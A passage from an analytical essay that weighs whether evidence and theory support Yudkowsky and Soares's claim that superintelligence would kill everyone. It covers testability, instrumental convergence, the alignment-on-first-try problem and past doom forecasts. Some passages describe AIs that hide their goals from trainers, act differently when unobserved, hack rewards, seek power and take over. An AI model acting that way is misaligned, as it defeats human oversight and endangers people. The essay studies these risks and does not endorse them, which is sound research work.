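S.K. replies that human drives might be no safer, since aligning an AI that had them could be as hard as stopping the Germans from embracing Nazism. This is a fair warning about danger in general, but with it S.K. concedes that the misconduct may not be alien. The step from misconduct to human extinction then needs other support.

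Yudkowsky and Soares weaken their own test by warning that it would be a mistake to assume confidently that lessons from language models will carry over to superintelligence. A breakthrough might produce a new kind of AI, or AIs might rebuild themselves. In either case, how AIs behave today would be weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave, so Yudkowsky and Soares can't dismiss good behaviour on these grounds and still count bad behaviour as support for their argument.

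### Three replies to the charge

Some defenders of the doom argument say that they did make risky predictions. They expected general-purpose AI agents when many people thought these were impossible or generations away, or expected AI to remain a set of specialised tools. This reply succeeds against anyone who gave capable AI agents a 10% chance, and the likelihood ratio may be large. How well particular people's predictions turned out is a separate matter.

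The arrival of capable agents isn't evidence against the view of Barnett and his co-authors, whose company was counting on them too. Someone who warns that a kitchen fire will spread has made a risky prediction if a neighbour expects it to go out. But if another neighbour agrees that it will spread and thinks the family will get out in time, the growing fire doesn't show which of them is right about the family.

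The next reply is that the doom theory and an optimistic theory are equally untestable. If both predict exactly the same things until superintelligence arrives, no earlier observation can test one against the other, so it makes no sense to call only one of them unfalsifiable. The logic is correct. In the arithmetic above, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and the woman who began at 10% would stay at 10%.

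But the reply is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky and Soares than for a cautious critic. Someone who thinks superintelligence might or might not be deadly can accept having no decisive evidence. Soares puts the probability of catastrophe above 95%, and if no observation favours his view over its rivals, all of that confidence has to come from the theoretical argument. The theories also differ on some of what happens before the end. Barnett and his co-authors expect developers to make AI steadily safer by releasing it, finding problems and fixing them. They cite the growing obedience of OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-5. If AIs became harder to control with each generation despite those efforts, that would be evidence against their theory.

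Other defenders say that some predictions are easy calls, meaning that one can know the outcome without knowing anything about the path to it. Yudkowsky and Soares's own example, a melting ice cube, is a poor one, because anyone who predicts that the ice will have melted in ten minutes can also predict that it will be smaller in five. Similarly, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can usually say beforehand where it will appear in the sky.

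A radioactive atom is a better example. If its half-life is one minute, nobody can say when it will decay, and nothing about it changes until it does. Yet its chance of surviving an hour is one half to the sixtieth power, or less than one in a billion billion. So an end can be predictable even when there are no visible signs of it beforehand. But physicists know this about atoms because they have measured the decay of enormous numbers of them, and nobody has comparable measurements of superintelligences.

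There may still be good reasons to expect few early signs. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that the dangerous behaviour may not appear, or may be trivially easy to counter, until AI systems are very capable. If a person can think of a way to deceive trainers that current models can't carry out, the commenter thinks that is reason enough to worry that a later model will. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that for some parts of an AI's design, people will have to rely on a theory of cognition that works on "the first high-stakes real-world attempt".

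If that is right, no number of successful early tests could prove superintelligence safe. Early tests could still be useful, though, and failing to prove safety would not prove doom. Barnett and his co-authors expect a long middle period in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances and not in others. They compare these AIs to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut off but which couldn't take over the world. As AI improves, people could look for such a period by checking whether serious problems show up while developers can still correct them, or whether AIs seem fine until they are too strong to stop.

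### Yudkowsky on "empiricism"

Yudkowsky's *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, published in March 2024, more than a year before that essay, attacks people who treat past safety as evidence that needs no interpretation. It tells a story about Bernie Bankman, who runs an investment scheme. Everyone who has withdrawn their money after two years has received 144% of their investment, a gain of 20% a year. The scheme's spokesperson calls this an empirical fact and dismisses any talk of fraud as elaborate theory.

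A character called the Epistemologist answers that predicting the next payments from the past ones always takes some theory. Nobody has observed whether Bankman is honest or scheming, and either theory explains why he has paid everyone so far, because a swindler pays early investors to attract later ones. Yudkowsky then argues that people who expect superintelligence to be nice because present models are nice are also relying on a theory, even if they call it empiricism.

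He also gives the example of two people describing a coin, one who says it is fair and another who says it always lands heads. If the coin is fair, a single flip has an even chance of refuting the second person, while no flip could refute the first. It would still be unreasonable to assume that every coin always lands heads. It is useful for a belief to be easy to refute, but a belief that is hard to refute can still be true.

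Yudkowsky is right about both, but he leaves out that evidence can count against a theory without refuting it. If the coin lands heads ten times in a row, that result is 1,024 times as probable under "always heads" as under "fair". This doesn't strictly refute the view that the coin is fair, but someone who holds it should have changed her mind some flips ago. In the same way, a long run of well-behaved AIs would count against the doom theory, unless good behaviour was just as likely under that theory as under its rivals.

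Bankman's investors could also check for fraud by asking for the accounts, or by all trying to withdraw their money on the same day. And the Epistemologist suspects fraud partly because he knows, from experience with honest and dishonest investors, that steady gains of 20% a year are "really quite amazingly hard". Anyone who applies the story to AI has to supply a substitute for that experience.

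The essay is only a partial defence against the later charge. It answers Barnett and his co-authors' point that millions of people use AI every day without catching it in a murderous plot, but not their request for predictions about earlier systems. One LessWrong reviewer also doubted that anyone really made the argument the essay criticises, having looked for people who argued this way in 2024 and found none.

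The essay does, however, contain a sketch of what to expect from earlier systems. Another character divides the future into five stages, and admits that they are oversimplified:

1. AIs seem compliant, and aren't smart enough to consider wiping anyone out.
2. AIs that are still "wild and loose and dumb" talk openly about doing so, and companies train them to stop talking about it.
3. AIs have more coherent goals, but training can still suppress the ones they reveal.
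4. AIs hide their goals and show their trainers what the trainers want to see.
5. AIs calculate that they would win, and kill everyone.

This is a real intermediate prediction, but it is hard to test because in the fourth stage the doom theory predicts the same pleasant behaviour as the theory that AIs really are pleasant. A defender can attribute a rise in misbehaviour to the second or third stage and a fall to the fourth. To avoid Popper's complaint that Adler's theory could explain any behaviour, the defender has to say in advance how a fall caused by concealment would differ from one caused by successful alignment.

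### What to look for

Optimists differ about how strongly they expect success. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argues that AIs are already starting to do what their users intend. It calls them "really nice and somewhat naive" and sees little sign that harder training on imperfect measures produces an AI that values the wrong things, as in the classic story. Barnett and his co-authors make a weaker prediction. They regard flattery and reward hacking (getting a high score on a task in a way its designers didn't intend) as real problems that developers can fix.

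The table lists early observations that bear on each step of the doom argument. An observation is a good test if its probability under the doom theory is very different from its probability under rival theories.

| Step of the argument | What to observe | Would support it | Would weaken it | What rivals expect | How well it discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies will build AI that surpasses people | How capable AI agents become | Agents handle long and varied tasks, including AI research | Progress stalls for many years, well short of human experts | Sceptics about AI's abilities expect a stall. Barnett and colleagues expect capable agents | Well against those sceptics, hardly at all against optimists about safety |
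| Developers have little control over an AI's goals | Whether safety training carries over to new situations | Models behave well in situations like their training and badly in unfamiliar ones | Good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations that outsiders pick | Training shapes behaviour predictably, so it mostly carries over | Well, if testers pick the situations in advance and models take them for real |
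| Problems with an AI's goals get worse as it gets smarter | Whether misbehaviour rises or falls with capability | Serious misbehaviour rises, or falls only on tests that models recognise | It falls from each generation to the next, even when models don't suspect a test | It falls as developers find and fix problems | Poorly if testers count only visible misbehaviour, better if they can rule out concealment |
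| An AI with almost any goal would seek power | Whether agents seek resources beyond their task | Agents on unrelated tasks gather money, computing power or access they don't need | Agents that could easily gather them leave them alone | Some agents do it, mainly when their instructions or training encourage it | Fairly well, if it happens unprompted on many kinds of task |
| A superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill people | Whether systems able to do serious harm refrain | Systems do harm when it serves their goals and they expect to get away with it | Systems repeatedly pass up real chances | Systems refrain, apart from occasional failures | Potentially very well, but poorly while AIs are too weak to win |
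| Humanity would lose | How AIs fare against determined human opponents | AIs beat well-prepared people in many fields, including physical ones | AIs keep getting stuck on physical obstacles | Kaveh expects physical obstacles to hold | Well on power, not at all on goals |

The trend in misbehaviour is the observation people are most likely to misread. To use invented figures, suppose a fall in visible misbehaviour is 50% likely under the doom theory, since companies train against whatever they can see, and 80% likely under a rival theory. Someone who gave the doom theory a 10% chance should then lower that to about 6%. Suppose researchers also show that misbehaviour has fallen when models did not detect that they were being observed, and that this combined result was only 10% likely under the doom theory and 60% likely under the rival. The original 10% should then fall below 2%, because a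 test that rules out concealment separates the two theories much better.

Comparing companies is unreliable for a different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that most of their laboratory examples of worrying behaviour involve Anthropic's model Claude because Anthropic sets up the relevant experiments and other developers barely check. A company that looks harder will find more, so a rising count of incidents may only reflect more testing. Researchers need to run the same tests on successive models and keep those tests out of training.

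Whether safety training carries over to new situations bears most directly on the claim that developers can't choose an AI's goals, but it is hard to decide what counts as new. A model that has learned not to cheat at programming and then doesn't cheat at accounting has applied the lesson to a slightly different situation. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with a much larger change, from an AI that people can overrule to one that they can't. No experiment on a weaker system can fully reproduce that change, but consistent success in situations increasingly unlike training would be more likely if training shapes goals reliably than if it only changes surface behaviour.

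The row on resources covers a test of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and continued operation. An agent that takes more computing power than it is allowed, to finish its job sooner, would be weak evidence, since an impatient employee might do the same. Stronger evidence would be agents on unrelated jobs repeatedly acquiring resources that didn't help with any of those jobs. Even then, the agents might be imitating stories about machines seizing power, which are common in the text language models learn from. Researchers could check by training models without such stories and seeing whether the behaviour persists.

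Restraint by powerful AIs should be the best evidence against the doom theory, but it is also the easiest to explain away. If an AI attacks only when it calculates that it will win, as in Yudkowsky's fifth stage, then any AI that hasn't attacked may have judged itself too weak. A defender can say this about each new model. The way to prevent this is to name the dangerous level of ability before AIs reach it. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to doing so in their book's story, where they suggest that an AI no smarter than a human genius could already outcompete people. If they stand by that, AIs at that level passing up many real chances to escape human control would be strong evidence against the theory.

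## How strong the theoretical argument is

Nobody can yet run the most decisive tests of the doom argument, so Soares's confidence of more than 95% has to come mainly from theory. That theory depends mostly on three claims: that training doesn't give an AI the goals its developers aim at, that an AI with almost any goal would seek power, and that developers must get alignment right on the first try. The final probability also depends on how someone combines such claims, and two reasonable-looking methods can give very different answers.

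### Does training produce the goals it aims at?

Yudkowsky and Soares support this claim with an analogy to evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, natural selection favoured animals that passed on more copies of their genes. If it had produced people who wanted exactly that, men would be eager to donate to sperm banks and hardly anyone would use contraception. Instead, people want sweet food, sex, friendship and status, which once led to more descendants but often no longer do. Natural selection corresponds to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts an AI's weights during training. Leaving many descendants corresponds to getting a high training score, and human desires correspond to whatever goals the AI ends up with.

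Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that there is no simple relationship between what programmers intend and what a mature AI will want. They compare this to evolution, where an observer of early life could not have predicted ice cream or the peacock's tail. Barnett and colleagues quote them as calling the AI's eventual preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

Barnett and his co-authors object that gradient descent has much finer control than natural selection had. Natural selection could change only genes, which contain very little of what ends up in a brain. The human genome has about three billion letters, whereas an adult brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections, and experience does much to shape them. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network directly. On this view, evolution is like someone who designs a learning procedure and then leaves it to run,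 so it's no surprise that the results were odd. Gradient descent is more like the learning a brain does within one lifetime, which Barnett and his co-authors consider fairly predictable. For example, a child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

The objection greatly weakens the analogy. Evolution still selected for one thing and produced creatures that wanted others. But this is a single example from a cruder process, so it can't show that a more precise process will almost inevitably go wrong.

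Developers can control a model's weights without controlling its goals, though. Gradient descent changes the weights in whatever direction improves the score on the training examples. If an intended goal and an unintended one lead to the same behaviour on all those examples, they earn the same score. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. The agent came to pursue the keys for their own sake, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Sometimes the score itself is faulty. Researchers rewarded another agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head.

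The comparison with upbringing is also less reassuring than it looks. A child who is taught that lending at interest is wrong has an instinct to care what adults think, while a network starts from random numbers. People who grow up with a taboo also don't always respect it when breaking it is profitable. Merchants in medieval Europe, for example, devised contracts that paid interest under other names.

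Thorstad, a philosopher, doubts that the agents with the keys and the bucket tell us much about advanced AI, because they were very simple systems. Language models have learned from text about nearly every area of human knowledge, and any current one can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. He also tested an old worry of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to find a cure for cancer. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

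This is good evidence against the fear that AI will interpret instructions absurdly literally. It is weaker evidence about AI's goals, because a system can represent what people want without having the same goals, just as a fraudster can understand honesty without being honest. Companies also train models to give this sort of answer, and the answer had no practical consequences in this case.

Thorstad's point about degrees of misalignment is harder to answer. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. An AI would cause a catastrophe only if it cared far too little about people keeping control of their future, or wanted something else so much that it outweighed that concern. The keys, the bucket and the evolution analogy all suggest that an AI's goals will differ from the intended ones, but not that they will differ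 by this much.

A defender of Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that small differences in values matter more as an AI becomes more powerful. A system that valued human happiness but not human freedom might be a pleasant assistant, but if it ruled, it could put the whole population on happiness drugs. Not every difference becomes more harmful with power, though. A superintelligence that was slightly too fond of green tea might leave the world with contented people and many tea plantations. Which differences training tends to leave behind is an empirical question, and experiments with current models can address part of it. Theory gives good reason to expect that developers won't get exactly the goals they intend, but that is a much weaker claim than "vanishingly unlikely".

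### Would an AI with almost any goal seek power?

The claim that it would rests on instrumental convergence. In Russell's stock example, even a robot that cares only about fetching coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in 2012. He argued that some things, such as resources, would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them.

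Thorstad accepts that power is useful but rejects the inference. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that pursuing some power is very different from pursuing enough to rule the world. He wants his salary every month, for example, and this threatens no one. The argument for catastrophe therefore needs a much stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. It holds that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue things like power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Thorstad examines the leading arguments for this claim and finds that none establishes it.

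Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalise the thesis in 2021. In a simplified example, an agent can settle permanently in any one of ten states, one of which is being switched off, and each state is given a different value at random. Being switched off will have the highest value only one time in ten, so nine times out of ten the agent will try to avoid it. Turner and colleagues proved a more general result about all the ways of shuffling any set of values among the states. When one option leads to a larger set of possibilities than another, at least as many shuffles favour the option with the larger set as favour the other.

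Thorstad replies with a thought experiment he calls Dreamland. Suppose developers replace the single switched-off state in the simplified example with 91 harmless ones in which the agent counts sheep and can never leave. There are now a hundred states, and by the same reasoning 91% of agents will choose to count sheep forever. If that is correct, developers have an easy way to make AI safe. If it is silly, because any sophisticated agent would regard the sheep-counting states as much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to whether an agent will resist shutdown.

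Thorstad's deeper objection is that nobody assigns values by shuffling them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most shuffles of his values would make him a criminal. That doesn't mean he could easily have become one, because his upbringing didn't shape his values at random. Likewise, an AI that learns its values from reasonably good training may be much more likely to end up with some values than with others.

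Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. He then considers a "random agent", which always chooses the option with the highest expected utility (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability). Nobody knows anything about the agent's values in advance, so every outcome is equally likely to be the one it most prefers.

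Tarsney proves that if such an agent must choose between two positions, and one offers everything the other does and more, the agent is more likely to choose that one. If it extends the agent's possibilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will choose it with probability 1. With a little idealisation, the proofs also cover survival, because an agent that stays alive has other options besides doing nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do.

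Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney shows that it is then often impossible to say which position a random agent would prefer. In a version of his example with ten possible outcomes, the agent can either rule out one outcome of its choice, which leaves the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of one outcome to 25%, which leaves each of the others at about 8%. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with all the rest will rule that outcome out. An agent that cares only about getting one particular outcome will choose the 25%, because ruling out a different outcome would give it only an 11% chance. Which choice gives more power therefore depends on what the agent wants.

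The instrumental convergence thesis is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, where absolute power means the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Tarsney finds that such a chance would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, whatever their goals, unless they already expected to do very well without that power or would have to give up too much to seek it. In a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for that much power, the thesis may be little help in predicting what an AI would do.

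Tarsney's condition supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because a superintelligence that outdid all of humanity at strategy and science would have a better chance of near-absolute power than any human ruler has had. His assumption of random values supports it less. He doesn't claim that real AIs will have close to random values, and he allows that they might predictably have little interest in power, or be aligned well enough that their power does no harm. Instrumental convergence is therefore alarming only if training has already failed to produce decent goals, so it isn't an independent reason to expect doom.

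Seeking power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get a topping just by suggesting it. In his sense, each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, which again depends on their goals.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, defend the thesis against two further doubts. The first is that an AI may act on a jumble of habits that happened to work in training, rather than maximise anything. They answer that planning is so useful that a highly capable AI would almost certainly be able to do it, and that by planning, it would discover the advantages of power. The second doubt, from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, is that extreme power rarely serves a goal better than a moderate amount. They agree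 that an AI that only wanted to "have fun tonight" would have little use for world domination. But they expect developers to have strong incentives to build AIs with open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, for which more power is always useful. They also think that an AI far superior to humanity could take over with little effort or risk.

Even so, they call the argument from instrumental convergence credible rather than established, and say that establishing it would probably take extensive empirical evidence. Thorstad asks for proof that many kinds of agent would go to catastrophic lengths. Neither they nor Tarsney provides one, though the lack of a proof falls far short of showing that AIs wouldn't go to such lengths.

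### Must alignment work on the first try?

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the gap between "before" and "after" the greatest difficulty in aligning a superintelligence. Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist when people change its goals, so engineers can find and correct its faults. After the gap, an AI that tried to kill everyone would succeed, so methods that engineers could test only on weaker AIs must work on the first attempt. Designers of space probes face a milder version of this problem, since they can't send out a mechanic after launch. They sometimes succeed, but they have well-tested theories of how rockets and materials behave, and Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers have nothing comparable.

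Barnett and colleagues doubt there is a sharp line between the time before AI could defeat humanity and the time after. They imagine that people use genetic engineering to make each generation smarter than the last. Eventually the enhanced humans could easily defeat everyone else, but it would be odd to say that people had only one try at making the technology safe. They could have learned from problems in earlier generations while there was still time to adjust. If AI also improves gradually, developers should get many tries.

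Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a story about someone who tries to enslave young dragons. In the story, it helps little if the dragons grow up slowly, because once mature they will all look at each other, nod, and "then roast you". Barnett and his co-authors reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them easier to tame.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a better argument than the one about dragons. Suppose a country is considering making a man called Bob its dictator, and first lets him rule a small town to see whether he abuses his position. The townspeople can still beat him up, so his good behaviour there is poor evidence of what he would do with an army. The problem remains if Bob gains power gradually, because at some point he becomes able to keep power against everyone's wishes, and nobody has seen how he behaves in that position.

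Optimists can accept this and still expect Bob's career to be informative. If he secretly wanted to be a tyrant as he rose from mayor to governor to president, he would have to hide it perfectly at every stage, including the early ones when he was still bad at most things. Likewise, it would be strange if an AI that failed at many ordinary tasks always succeeded at hiding its goals.

How convincing this is depends on which abilities appear first. Suppose AIs become good at hiding their intentions well before they can take over. Until then, they would look harmless in every test, and developers would have learned only from the failures of weaker AIs that were bad at hiding. If AIs instead start to misbehave while they are still clumsy, and each generation differs only slightly from the last, developers should see many botched attempts before a successful one. We can't tell from theory alone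 which order to expect.

The existence of a gap also doesn't show that methods will fail to cross it. A bicycle that works in Ohio will generally work in Sydney, even if nobody has tested it there, because the differences between the two places have little effect on bicycles. Yudkowsky and Soares can correctly reply that the difference between being unable and able to take over matters a great deal for an AI with bad goals, but it would matter much less for an AI with good ones. The argument therefore depends again on how well training shapes goals.

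Optimists tend to overlook that gradual progress, by allowing many tries, also creates many chances to fail. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) argues that new abilities will sometimes exceed what the safety methods of the day can handle, and that the risk from these periods adds up over a long enough time. If each generation of very powerful AI has a 2% chance of destroying humanity, the total risk after twenty generations is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. But if the risk starts at 2% and developers learn enough from each generation to halve it in the next, the total stays below 4% however many generations follow. The long-run risk therefore depends on whether safety improves faster than the danger grows, which can't be determined from the claim that there will be only one first try.

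### From separate claims to a single number

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, made the best-known attempt to turn this kind of argument into a probability in a 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He divided the argument into six steps, which Thorstad sets out. By 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
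3. It will be much harder to build aligned agents than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all control.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of six steps, assuming all the earlier ones had come true, and multiplied the estimates to get about 5%, a figure he later raised. Someone can think each step is more likely than not and still conclude that catastrophe is very unlikely. If every step were 60% likely, for example, the result would be 0.6⁶, or just under 5%.

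Soares objects that lists like this bias the answer downwards. People hesitate to give any single step a probability of 98% or 99%, so a long enough list can make almost anything look unlikely. When they judge a later step, they also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier ones have already happened. For example, if companies have released misaligned agents that are grabbing power, people have probably been careless for years, which makes them more likely to fail to stop the agents.

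Soares also thinks the list is structured wrongly, because there are many routes to disaster and a good outcome needs many things to go right. If humanity had to clear six hurdles to survive, with a 60% chance of clearing each, its chance of survival would be just under 5% and its chance of doom about 95%. If the same six estimates instead described steps that must all happen for a catastrophe, the chance of doom would be just under 5%.

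This shows that splitting a question into steps can produce a badly wrong estimate, but it gives no reason to prefer the high answer. Listing the things that must go right to avoid disaster can just as easily make the estimate too high. Choosing between that list and a list of things that must go wrong requires knowing whether AI is safe unless several things go wrong, or dangerous unless several things go right.

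Cappelen and colleagues describe four "survival stories", or ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI, or humanity might ban it. If somebody does build it, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable any system whose goals would lead it to do so (oversight). Doom happens only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance of failing, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

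These figures include the chance that nobody builds such an AI, but Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis is about what happens if somebody does. To get closer to their question, we can assume that the scientific barriers and the ban have failed and multiply only the other two chances of failure. The last column of the table gives the result for five imaginary people from the paper.

| Imaginary person | Chance that barriers, ban, alignment and oversight each work | Chance of doom | Chance of doom if extremely powerful AI exists |
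|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% | 25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% | 30% |
| Believer in a ban | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 65.6% | 81% |

The moderate optimist puts the overall chance of doom at 6.25%, but at one in four if anyone builds extremely powerful AI. The pessimist's estimate is still well below Soares's. To reach 95% in the last column, someone would have to give alignment and oversight each about a 97.5% chance of failing.

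The comparison is rough, mostly in ways that favor the book's thesis. Besides extinction, Cappelen and colleagues count as doom a drastic fall in the human population and a world in which AIs are so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They also consider a period of a few thousand years. Counting only extinction should give lower figures. On the other hand, "extremely powerful" covers any AI able to threaten humanity's survival, which might be less capable than a superintelligence and easier to oversee.

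Leonard Dung, in a commentary on the paper, points out that the method will overestimate the danger if it leaves out ways to survive. For example, many superhuman AIs with different goals might prevent each other from taking over, even if people could control none of them. Lists like Carlsmith's have the opposite weakness because they leave out other routes to catastrophe, such as people deliberately misusing AI. Dung therefore recommends using both, with the survival stories giving an upper bound on the risk and Carlsmith's kind of list giving a lower one. This is a sensible way to handle missing stories, but it can't correct bad estimates for the stories already listed. If the true chance that alignment fails is 90% and someone estimates 50%, the resulting "upper bound" may be far too low.

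In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues agree that their method gives an upper bound in principle, but they doubt that it overestimates by much. They compare using it to predicting whether a friend will come to a party. Someone who has considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter may have missed a reason for staying away, but probably not an important one. The comparison is generous to their case, because we know from experience why people miss parties but have no experience of a civilisation living alongside superintelligence.

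They are more modest about instrumental convergence. They write that its exact force is still under investigation, and they need it only to take "a few percentage points" off the chance that alignment succeeds. That is enough to support their conclusion that the chance of doom is significant, at least 5% or so. Yudkowsky and Soares need it to lower the chance of successful alignment by far more.

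### Can theory justify near-certainty?

Nobody has measured how far an AI's goals tend to differ from the intended ones, how much power agents with such goals would seek, or how often safety methods that work on weak systems fail on strong ones. Anyone who is nearly certain of doom would therefore have to rely on the reasoning alone.

That reasoning might be wrong. Suppose a reader finds it so persuasive that she thinks doom is 99% likely if the reasoning is sound. She is 85% sure that it is sound, and would put the chance of doom at 40% if it turned out to contain a mistake. Her overall probability should be

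0.85 × 0.99 + 0.15 × 0.40 ≈ 90%.

To get above 95%, she would have to be more than 93% sure that the reasoning contains no serious mistake. Few people should trust a long informal argument about an unprecedented machine that much, especially when specialists such as Thorstad and Tarsney still disagree about how much follows from one of its main premises. She could trust the argument less and still get above 95% only if she thought doom was nearly certain for other reasons, and those reasons would need the same scrutiny.

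Theory can still justify a great deal of worry. Developers have no proof that training produces the goals they intend, an AI with bad goals and a real chance of near-absolute power would often have reason to seize that power, and nobody can safely test beforehand what it will do once it can. A reasonable person could conclude from these points that superintelligence built with present methods would be more likely than not to end in catastrophe. A reasonable person could also put the chance at one in four, because theory doesn't settle how badly goals go wrong or whether developers can correct them in time. To justify the claim that "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", Yudkowsky and Soares need evidence about how AI systems behave.

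## What past predictions show

Anyone who distrusts the theory can look at past predictions instead. People have predicted catastrophe many times, and some participants in the current debate have been making predictions about AI for more than twenty years.

### Earlier forecasts of catastrophe

In 1798 the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued that population tends to grow by multiplication while the food supply grows only by addition. If population doubled every 25 years and the harvest grew by its original amount over the same period, then after 225 years there would be 512 times as many people and only ten times as much food. Malthus expected hunger and disease to keep the population from growing that large, and he concluded that most people would always live close to starvation. The world now has about eight times as many people as in his day, and most of them eat better.

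The biologist Paul Ehrlich made a bolder prediction in *The Population Bomb* (1968), that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed a few million people in that decade, far fewer than he predicted. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and her co-authors, used a computer model called World3 to project population, industry, food, resources and pollution. It concluded that if trends continued, growth would end within a hundred years, probably in a sudden decline. That period runs until 2072, so the prediction hasn't failed yet, although people often list it among the failed prophecies.

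In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026), a computer scientist who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, compares people who warn about AI to religious movements that expected the world to end soon. He thinks computers have given such people a new source of authority, the "illusory objectivity" of charts and simulations. In his account, they find something that grows exponentially, project it forward and announce that everyone will die unless people listen. They then ask for credit for what they got right and dismiss their mistakes because the curve is still rising.

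This describes *AI 2027*, with its dated milestones, better than it describes Yudkowsky and Soares. Their book gives no date, and its core argument would be the same if AI improved slowly.

Ehrlich's failure is still a warning to Yudkowsky and Soares, because he was right that the population would keep growing. The world's population has more than doubled since 1968, and forecasters could project it quite well. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* includes a 1980 forecast that the population would be 6.35 billion in 2000, when it was actually about 6.1 billion. Ehrlich was wrong about what would follow, because he underrated how much more food farmers could grow with new varieties of wheat and rice, fertiliser and irrigation. Someone could likewise be right that AI will surpass humanity and wrong that it will kill everyone.

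Recht also argues that scenarios like *AI 2027* are "design documents, not forecasts". They draw on conversations with engineers and speeches by executives, so they describe what companies with trillions of dollars already plan to build. If so, their correct predictions are less impressive, since it's fairly easy to predict that a rich company will do what it has announced. But this also weakens Recht's comparison, because nobody in 1968 was spending a fortune to cause a famine, whereas Recht himself says the companies badly want to build superintelligence. He caricatures them when he adds that they want it to rule the Earth, "either by killing us all or making us pets". The executives want a machine that serves people, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they will get one.

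### How much the failures count

Anyone who examines the record of extinction forecasts will find that every one has failed, because if one had come true, nobody would be left to examine it. The record would look the same whether the forecasters were all cranks or humanity had survived several real dangers by luck.

This is correct, but it excuses only failed predictions of extinction, which Malthus and Ehrlich didn't make. If hundreds of millions of people had died as Ehrlich predicted, billions would have survived to record it, so his failure is evidence against forecasters who reason as he did. If humanity had often escaped extinction by luck, we would expect history to contain many disasters that killed, say, half the people in the world, since smaller disasters are usually more common than bigger ones. Recorded history contains none. That is reassuring about older dangers, but it is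 weak evidence about a machine that nobody has built before.

People sometimes prevent a predicted disaster by acting on the warning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit the gases and later phased most of them out, and the ozone layer is recovering. That recovery doesn't count against the warning. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people will heed their warning too, and because their thesis is conditional, an international ban would leave it untested rather than refuted. Ehrlich's forecast can't be defended this way, because he wrote that the famines would come "in spite of any crash programs" started at that point.

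The choice of reference class, the set of past cases to which we compare a new one, matters even more. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn a record into a probability by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After a hundred prophecies that all failed, it gives the next one a chance of 1 in 102, or about 1%. Someone who compares superintelligence to machines that engineers couldn't fully test beforehand will get a much higher figure, since many new rockets have failed on their first flight. Someone who compares it to what happened to orangutans when a cleverer species wanted their land may go higher still. Each comparison is partly apt, and we can't determine from the record which similarity matters most.

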